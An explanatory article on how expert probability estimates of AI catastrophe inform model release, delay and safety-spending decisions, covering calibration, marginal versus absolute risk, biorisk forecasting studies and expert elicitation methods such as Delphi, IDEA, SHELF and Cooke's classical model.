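# How expert probability estimates of catastrophe inform development and release decisions

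## Probability estimates of catastrophe and the decisions they feed

Organisations that build or oversee dangerous technology sometimes ask experts how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, meaning an event above a stated level of harm. The answers help them decide whether to release the technology, delay it or pay for more protection. When there are too few past cases to supply a probability, organisations can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting one from people who know the subject. In artificial intelligence (AI), estimates come from panels of forecasters, developers' published assessments of their own models, and individuals who state a "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. AI has not yet caused such a disaster, so no one can calculate the probability from past cases.

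### Probability without past cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes at least three meanings that philosophers attach to the word "probability": the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical feature of the world, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay within 10,000 years. An expert who puts an AI catastrophe at 2% is stating a degree of confidence, not a frequency, since there is no long run of similar worlds in which to count catastrophes. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates this kind of probability with a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against a wrist. The coin has already landed, so the 50% describes the person's ignorance of the result rather than a property of the coin.

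A probability that expresses a degree of belief still means something. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it through betting. Your probability for an event is 2% if £2 is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens. This definition works badly for the end of the world, because a winner would have little chance to spend the money. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man in the UK who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Frank Ramsey, who worked out a similar theory in the 1920s, called probability a measure of belief "qua basis of action" (as a basis for action), which suits estimates of catastrophe better. By that standard, a manager who says 2% but would do exactly the same things at 0.002% should explain what the estimate is for.

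Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 and 1% for one by 2100 has made a mistake, since the longer period contains the shorter. Ramsey pointed out that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An organiser can check for such errors without knowing whether a catastrophe will occur. But the check is weak, because two experts can answer 0.01% and 40% to the same question and both be coherent.

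People would normally choose between expert estimates by checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. About one in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10% happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, especially when the events are rare. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, another gives 10%, and no catastrophe happens. The first expert gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only 1.1. It would take about 25 independent outcomes without a catastrophe to raise that ratio to 10 to 1, or about 255 if the experts had said 0.1% and 1%. A single catastrophe would favour the higher forecast 10 to 1, but if it caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

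A well-calibrated forecaster can still be less accurate than a badly calibrated one, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits to the philosopher James Joyce. If it rains on five days out of ten, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who says 80% before each wet day and 20% before each dry one is badly calibrated, because it rained every time she said 80%, but her forecasts are more accurate and more useful.

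The usual remedy is to rely on forecasters' records on easier questions. Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* acknowledges that the superforecasters' record covers "short time horizons". It is reasonable to hope that their skill extends to forecasts about 2100, but this has not yet been shown.

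### Release, delay and spending

How likely a catastrophe is, taken alone, settles very little. A decision-maker needs to know how the probability changes with the choice, which calls for conditional forecasts: probabilities given that something else is true, such as that a company releases a model with certain safeguards. For a release, the quantity of interest is

P(catastrophe, given release) − P(catastrophe, given no release),

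and somebody then has to set that difference against the benefits of releasing. A decision to delay needs figures for more than one date. How far would the risk fall after six more months of safety work, and what would rivals put out in the meantime? Spending needs the fall in risk that the money buys. A $50 million programme that cuts the chance of an event killing 100,000 people from 2.0% to 1.9% saves 100 lives in expectation, at $500,000 each, and the sum comes out the same if the chance falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. So two experts who disagree tenfold about the danger may still agree about the budget.

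Different people make these decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Under these rules, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment and any resulting plans. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Governments can also intervene. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* mentions the suspension because it came just after the institute had asked a panel when a major government would first restrict a release. Developers, governments and private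 funders can all pay for protection, and the governments and funders need not share the developer's view of the risk.

### From question to action

Six links connect an expert's belief to a decision. First, somebody frames a question. Experts answer it (elicitation), and an organiser pools the answers, combining several people's probabilities into one. Analysts then build a risk estimate, usually by breaking a harmful scenario into steps and putting a figure on each. A decision rule compares the estimate with a limit or with the expected benefits. Finally, somebody acts on the result or does not.

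Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at biology, and the virologists who understand the risk best correctly believe that the release would raise the yearly chance of a very deadly epidemic from 1% to 3%. Their estimate may still fail to inform the decision. If the survey asks for the probability of "an AI catastrophe by 2100", their answer will hardly depend on this one model. If the developer polls its programmers instead, it won't get the virologists' estimate. If it polls both groups and reports the median, many guesses of 1% will outweigh a few well-founded answers of 3%. Even if the 3% reaches the analysts, they may apply it only to the public product and overlook contractors who use the model without filters. The company may have promised to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word, in which case the people who want to launch will find 3% acceptable.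 Even if the rule is clear, the estimate may arrive after the launch.

Anthropic published its first risk report (a developer's assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models and practices) in February 2026 and rated the risk very low. It later found that the report had left out the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models, where its filters against bioweapons requests had been off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company has since raised its February rating from very low to low. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that finding it makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

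The link between rule and action is the hardest to see from outside. In August 2026, Anthropic raised a risk rating in the same report that disclosed a more capable internal system, "Model 2", which it said it had no plans to release. The higher rating may not be why, since the company told reporters that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A few weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour rated "low rather than very low". Anthropic therefore held back one model and released another under the same higher rating, and neither case alone is evidence that the rating influenced the decision.

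### Marginal risk, absolute risk and where to draw the line

Marginal risk is the risk that one organisation's action adds to what others already impose. Absolute risk is the total risk, including what others would have imposed anyway. Marginal risk can be near zero even when absolute risk is large. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models. Either model alone would create a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and the second barely changes that chance because an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero by treating its rival's model as already available, so neither company's figures include the 2%.

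Marginal risk is popular for a good reason. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that absolute risk is hard to quantify when the outcomes are rare, depend on context and have left little evidence, while comparisons remain possible. The result then depends on the baseline, which might be human performance, the models of 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. At least six of the thirteen developers with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues find this odd, because an airline could hardly ask a regulator for looser rules on the ground that more passengers had died on another airline. They also warn that small increases in risk add up even when each is tolerable alone, and that some harms grow with the number of users regardless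 of what competitors do.

Anthropic answers that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. Under its policy up to 2025, it promised to bring the risk of its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a plan for the company and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic will not commit to following alone. Marginal risk is more useful to a company that controls only its own release, provided it has measured its rivals properly, while a regulator who can bind every developer at once should ask for absolute risk. Anthropic does commit to acknowledging when its models pose significant risk "in absolute terms", but by this it means the risk that remains after its own safeguards, which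 is narrower than the total across developers.

To inform a decision, either figure must be compared with a risk limit, the highest probability or expected harm that a decision-maker will accept. An example is a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of an event that kills 100,000 people. Most developers' commitments instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) referred to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" without giving a number. One capability threshold in version 3.4 is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or chemical weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

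Testers can partly determine whether a model gives that help. They have much less evidence for estimating the probability that one of those graduates will go through with an attack. With the threshold, they don't have to estimate it, but only because whoever chose the threshold already judged models below it safe enough, without having to state a probability. Deciding whether a model near the threshold has crossed it also takes expert judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the danger is plain. If he is right, developers' decisions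 ultimately depend on their judgement of the risk.

### What counts as a catastrophe

These probability estimates are meaningful only if the event is defined. Three definitions in current use come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Two are from its survey of May and June 2026, and the third is from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, its study of whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) make biological attacks more likely.

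| Level of harm | What else must hold | Period in the question |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | AI drives the event | Up to the end of 2050 |
| More than 100,000 deaths | Humans cause an epidemic, with or without AI | The single year 2028 |
| Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | AI directly causes the deaths, within a five-year span | Up to 2030, 2050 or 2100 |

A threshold of 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times higher than one of 50, and a tenth of humanity is roughly 8,000 times higher again. Because the definitions also differ in what they count, an event can meet a higher threshold without meeting a lower one. A cyberattack by an AI system that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would meet only the 50-death-or-$100-billion test. An engineered virus that killed 200,000 people, made without any AI, would meet only the epidemic test. A permanent loss of human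 control over governments, without any deaths, would fail both tests that count only deaths, although many people would call it the worst outcome. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples but no figure.

Estimates depend heavily on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A newspaper could accurately use the same survey to report that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, or that they think it is very unlikely.

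Fixing the definition narrows the disagreement but does not end it. The survey's lowest median probability for the death of a tenth of humanity is 0.08%, by 2030 and assuming slow progress. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, puts the probability of human extinction, a much stricter event, at more than 10% within the next decade. The summary above the article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which made his deadline about six years earlier without changing the 10%.

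## Asking a question whose answer bears on the decision

Suppose a company is deciding whether to hold back a new model for six months and asks two advisers for their p(doom). Anna says 20%, but she thinks the danger comes mostly from other companies and that a delay wouldn't change her estimate. Ben says 1%, and he thinks six more months of testing would cut that to 0.6%. Only Ben's beliefs give the company a reason to wait, even though his p(doom) is lower, and it won't learn this by asking for p(doom).

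Advisers can also support the same measure while disagreeing about how much risk it would remove. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If both camps expected a safety measure to remove a tenth of the risk, the worried camp would expect it to lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and the sceptics by 0.012 points. If the catastrophe killed everyone now alive, even the smaller reduction would save about a million lives in expectation, so both camps could support the measure at a moderate price.

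*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its two authors reposted in 2026, makes a different complaint. It argues that officials should not base policy on these numbers because no validated model or method supports them. The essay does not object to forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the institute's expert panel. Asking experts for the difference between two estimates does not fully answer this complaint, because the difference between two guesses is still a guess. But it lets an organiser narrow the question to an event and period for which experts have some evidence.

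### Writing the question

A usable question names an event and its cause, a level of harm, a date, the options under consideration and a way to settle the answer. For the delayed model, it might read:

> Suppose the company releases the model to the public on 1 March 2027, with its filters on biology requests switched on. What is the probability that people cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000 people before 1 March 2029? What is the probability if the company instead waits until 1 September 2027, allowing for anything its rivals would do differently as a result? The death toll will come from World Health Organization figures, and three named virologists will judge the cause.

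Besides the level of harm, the kinds of event a question covers can change the estimate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers the period up to January 2030. It counts accidents as well as attacks, and outbreaks among animals and crops as well as people, but only if the organism is engineered. RAND's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 7% in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic question, which requires more than 100,000 deaths, drew a median of 0.3% for one year, or about 1.2% over four. Different people answered, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But an engineered blight that destroyed wheat harvests could count under RAND's question and not the institute's, and the reverse is true of a natural Ebola strain that escaped from a laboratory.

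The question's date has to be close enough for the decision to matter, and each option should be one that a particular person or organisation could choose. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release, reports a survey in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk under two conditions. If things carried on as usual, they thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five. This suggests that the experts think mitigation would help a great deal. But no single organisation can choose "pragmatic mitigations", because the term covers reasonable and cost-effective measures in general. Counting the risks above 10% also doesn't show how far each probability fell. A risk that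 dropped from 60% to 12% would still be counted, while one that dropped from 11% to 9% would not.

The rule for settling a question can also make the answer less relevant to what the decision-maker wants to know. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of the general public and of experts such as computer scientists and economists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

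The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the US government's suspension of access to two Anthropic models on 12 June, because Anthropic had already released them. Forecasters who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a system rather than whether a company may publish it, and the US order fits that pattern. A company that used the 50% figure to plan for losing its customers would have been relying on a forecast of a slightly different event, a government blocking a model's release.

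An earlier LEAP question asked panel members what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario of AI progress had come closest to reality. Such answers are easy to score, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the expected share is not the scenario's probability. Suppose a scenario has a 5% chance of happening, and 80% of the panel will pick it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%, nearly three times the probability. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the report's main findings stood.

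### The 2025 biorisk study

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the fullest attempt to put such questions to specialists in biology. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The institute asked both groups how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

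The participants then answered again under thirteen hypothetical scenarios about what language models could do. In one, a model tested in the first quarter of 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems in troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute also asked about safeguards, but those questions assumed instead that AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

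| What the experts had to assume | Median expert's probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers about the capabilities. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because both assume that non-experts can make influenza. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the full paper gives 1.5% and then 0.4% but omits the 1.25%, so a reader could easily conclude that safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, a comparison the experts were not asked to make.

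Most experts expected models to gain the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, and the median forecast for the virology test was after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists. According to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh republished, SecureBio had been testing models for this capability without the forecasters' knowledge, and the institute planned to survey the same experts again.

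If the experts meant what they said, their probability for 2028 should now have been 1.5%, but a later survey casts doubt on whether they meant it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for a project that began in August 2025, four months after the o3 result. The median probability for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition of the event was slightly broader and also counted $1 trillion in damage. The median fell to 0.2% after a laboratory trial in which AI helped novices less than expected.

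These were different people, and some may not have known about the o3 result. Another possible explanation matters for anyone who writes conditional questions. A biologist who expects a capability in 2033 but is asked in early 2026 to imagine it will probably picture a world where AI is advancing quickly in every respect, including at guiding laboratory work. The 1.5% may be an estimate for that world. The high test score was less alarming when it arrived without the other advances. Surveying the original experts again would help to separate these explanations.

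No developer or government appears to have said publicly that it changed a decision because of the study. In the same period, according to Dnes.bg's *Ще ни отнеме ли ИИ работните места*, a Bulgarian article on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, large developers, including Anthropic, released models with stronger safeguards after failing to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. A company can reach that judgement by testing its models, without a forecast of epidemics.

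The study's most encouraging result is hard for any one organisation to use. The 0.4% estimate assumes safeguards that include keeping advanced models proprietary, defending them against "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and requiring firms that make custom DNA to check their customers and orders. A developer can do the first two for its own models, but only governments can make those checks compulsory. To decide how much to spend on its own defences, a developer needs to know what they would achieve with and without that requirement.

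### Subtracting one answer from another

For the virology test, the medians differ by 1.5% − 0.3% = 1.2 percentage points. If the epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that would mean 1,200 more expected deaths in 2028, and a deadlier epidemic would raise that number. On the same basis, the package of safeguards lowers the median by 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 points, or 850 fewer expected deaths.

The 1.2 points are only an approximation, because 0.3% is not the risk without the capability. It is the experts' overall probability, and it already allows for some chance that a model would pass the test in time. If E is the epidemic and C is the capability,

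P(E) = P(C) × P(E, given C) + P(not C) × P(E, given not C).

If an expert gives C a 10% chance, then 0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × P(E, given not C). The risk without the capability is therefore about 0.17%, and the difference is about 1.33 percentage points. The formula also exposes contradictions between estimates. An expert who holds both 0.3% and 1.5% cannot consistently give C more than a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%.

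The other difficulty is that 0.3% and 1.5% are medians, which may come from different people. Here are three invented experts who produce the same two medians:

| | Risk at baseline | Risk with the capability | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Expert C | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.1 |

The medians differ by 1.2 points, but two of the three experts think the capability adds only 0.1 points. To find the typical expert's view of the difference, an organiser should calculate the difference for each expert and then take the median. Means don't have this problem, since the mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means, but a single extreme answer can change a mean a lot.

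For one result in wave 9, the institute used the safer method. It calculated the share of all global catastrophic risk that each respondent attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares, which was 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

### Slow progress and slowing down

In wave 9, experts estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid, and 5% with no assumption about its pace. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

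The institute says only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, so the 8-point gap does not mean that slowing AI down would remove 8 points of risk. Part of the gap is probably an effect of speed, because both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The rest may come from whatever makes progress fast or slow, rather than from speed itself.

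As an extreme case, suppose powerful AI is either easy or hard to build, and nobody yet knows which. If it is easy, progress will be rapid and the risk by 2100 is 10% however much anyone tries to slow it, since somebody will eventually build something dangerous. If it is hard, progress will be slow and the risk is 2%. Forecasters who understood this would give exactly the answers in the survey, yet slowing down would not reduce the risk. The bias can also run the other way. If progress is slow because a near-disaster frightened governments into halting it, AI has already proved dangerous in the slow world, so comparing that world with the rapid one would understate the benefit of the halt.

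"Slow progress" could happen in too many different ways to guide a decision. A technical dead end, a recession and a treaty could each leave AI as no more than a capable assistant in 2030, but the remaining risk could differ in each case. A pause by a single company might not slow the field at all.

Investors often don't need to know whether one event causes another, because they only need to predict. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* describes a format in which people forecast an event twice, once assuming that something else happens and once assuming that it doesn't. In its example, a forecaster who learns that Microsoft's search engine Bing has at least 5% of the market may think a decline at Alphabet, Google's parent company, more likely. That helps someone who owns Alphabet shares. But someone deciding whether to spend money promoting Bing needs to know whether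 Bing's gains would cause the decline, and the forecast doesn't show this because a blunder at Google could have caused both.

A better question for a decision-maker specifies an action and who takes it, such as "the US and China agree in January 2027 to limit the computing power used to train any one model", and asks for the probability of catastrophe with and without that action. It helps to add that a coin toss decided whether the action was taken. Forecasters then can't treat the decision as evidence of how dangerous AI turned out to be, so any difference between their two answers has to come from the action. Only one of the answers can ever be scored, because only one of the options will happen.

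AI models can now answer such questions in bulk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. It was 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%, on the condition that AI capabilities six months later would be at the upper quartile of each model's own forecast. This condition, too, concerns the state of AI rather than anyone's choice. The institute has also published preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies, which are closer to what a government needs.

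### Choosing questions that would move the forecast

An organiser can think of far more conditions than experts have time to consider. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to choose among them. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters and asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. They then asked for events that would substantially change that probability and were at least 10% likely, either outright or given an earlier event in the same chain. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what their probability of extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

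A question is more informative the further its answer is expected to shift the main forecast, which depends on how likely the event is as well as how much it would change the forecast. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of extinction at 1%. One event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her forecast to 20%. If it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to about 0.81% to stay consistent, so the expected shift is 0.01 × 19 + 0.99 × 0.19, or about 0.38 percentage points. Another event has a 40% chance of happening and would raise her forecast only to 2%, but if it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to 0.33%. The expected shift is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.8 points, so the question about the second event is about twice as informative.

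McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Their best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, against 0.28% for the best platform question, so even a very good question would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

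The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which do not choose questions for what the answers would reveal about extinction. It also rests on hurried forecasts of very unlikely events by eight people who were relatively sceptical about the danger. The worried experts cared more about whether developers had aligned advanced AI with human values, so an answer that would change one group's estimates may barely change the other's.

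McCaslin and colleagues call their score the "value of information", a term that usually means how much the expected outcome improves if a question is answered before the decision. A question can do well on their score and be useless in that sense. If a company will release its model whenever it estimates the risk at below 3%, an answer that might move its estimate from 0.5% to 1.5% won't affect the decision, but one that might move it from 2.5% to 3.5% could stop the release. People will learn whether AI has caused mass deaths and governments have responded badly only long after the release, so a modestly informative test that finishes before the launch is more useful for that decision.

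The scores also depend on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds. The virology test gives reason to doubt that they can. Experts said a pass would raise their forecast fivefold, but after a model had passed, a later panel gave the original forecast of 0.3%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their own questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their views as they said they would.

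## Choosing experts and eliciting their probabilities

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. The best guide is how well someone did on closely related questions, but organisers rarely have that record. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise inviting anyone who can understand the question, not just the most senior specialists, and looking for people who differ in age, training and background. They suggest 10 to 20 people, although groups larger than 6 to 12 seem to give only slightly better answers.

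Knowing the subject still helps. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which, on technical questions, teachers at a technical training institution were better calibrated and gave more precise answers than their students. So an organiser should insist on relevant knowledge but not worry much about seniority among people who have it.

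### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously and give their reasons. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. There are usually two or three rounds. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous professor has less influence over the others. The summary can also show an expert that she misread a question, so she can correct her answer. Delphi works by email, so it can handle hundreds of people. But experts can't question one another, and some may move towards the group's average just because they have seen it, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right.

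The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi in which experts talk to each other between two rounds of estimates. They first *investigate* the question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's answers under codenames and *discuss* them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true value higher or lower. Each expert then makes a second private *estimate*, and the analyst *aggregates* these into a group answer. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree.

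Hemming and colleagues describe a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the group's mean to 10.16. After the panel discussed the estimates, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Using the median would have limited the outlier's effect without any discussion, but it would also discount an outlier who was right.

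IDEA is best known for its four-step question, in which experts estimate a quantity, such as how many of 100 novices could produce a virus in a laboratory if they had eight weeks and an AI model to help them.

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

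Asking for the extremes first stops people from settling on a best guess and then adding a little on each side. Suppose an expert answers 2, 12, 5 and 60%. To compare her with the others, the analyst stretches her range to a common level of confidence, such as 90%:

new low = 5 − (5 − 2) × 90/60 = 0.5

new high = 5 + (12 − 5) × 90/60 = 15.5

Earlier experiments found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst then widened their intervals to fit a different level.

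For the probability of a single event, IDEA drops the fourth step, the confidence rating, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. This also avoids a problem with rare events. Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 0.1%, an upper limit of 1% and a best guess of 0.3%, and is 50% confident in her range. Stretching that range linearly to 90% confidence produces a lower limit of −0.06%. The analyst would have to replace this with zero, as if she had said the event might be impossible. An organiser who needs the wider range should stretch it on a logarithmic scale rather than in percentage points, which gives about 0.04% to 2.6%.

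### SHELF

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, a small group of experts works towards one shared answer. The experts read a file of evidence, practise making probability judgements, and privately state their views on a quantity, for example by giving a median and quartiles. A facilitator turns each expert's judgements into a probability curve and shows the curves to the group. After a discussion, the experts agree on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after hearing everything they said, even if some of them hold a different view.

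A board that has to decide quickly may like a single answer with its reasons. But a forceful speaker can push the group towards her own view, and the final curve can hide a disagreement the board should know about. The facilitator should therefore report the private judgements as well. C. J. Williams and colleagues (2020) compare SHELF with Cooke's classical model, which combines the experts' answers with a formula, in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*.

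### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's model, published in 1991, the analyst tests the experts before deciding how much to trust them. The experts first answer seed questions, whose answers only the analyst knows. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used seed questions about past changes in food prices and real questions about future ones.

For each seed question, an expert usually gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall in these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, so for 20 seed questions the ranges should contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers.

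Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The calibration score C comes from

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in range k and pₖ is the share that should have. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts D into C, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

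The information score I rewards narrow ranges. For each seed question it is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

where rₖ is the fraction of the full span of plausible answers that range k covers. The analyst averages I over all the seed questions. An expert's weight is then proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off.

This example uses three invented experts who each answer 20 seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the plausible answers always run from 0 to 100, and each expert gives the same three values for every question. The cut-off is 0.05.

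| | Values given | True answers in each range | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 15, 50, 85 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Dev | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 75% |
| Ewan | 40, 50, 60 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 0% |

For Dev, D = 40 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.889) = 1.78, and a calibrated expert would score at least that badly 62% of the time. Carla is perfectly calibrated, but her ranges are so wide that she gets a third of Dev's weight. Ewan's ranges are the narrowest, but the truth fell outside his 90% range eight times instead of the expected two, so he gets no weight.

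Nobody can write seed questions about past AI catastrophes, but an organiser could ask how many suspicious DNA orders a firm refused last year, or how novices did in an unpublished laboratory trial. A good score would show that an expert knows the field and is honest about her uncertainty, but 20 questions are far too few to test whether an event she puts at 0.1% should be at 1%.

### The dispute over performance weights

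An organiser could avoid the work of setting Cooke's weights by giving every expert the same weight. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in early comparisons, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* gives two reasons to doubt that result. The researchers who ran the comparisons scored the results with Cooke's own formula, calibration times information, and they used the same seed questions that had set the weights.

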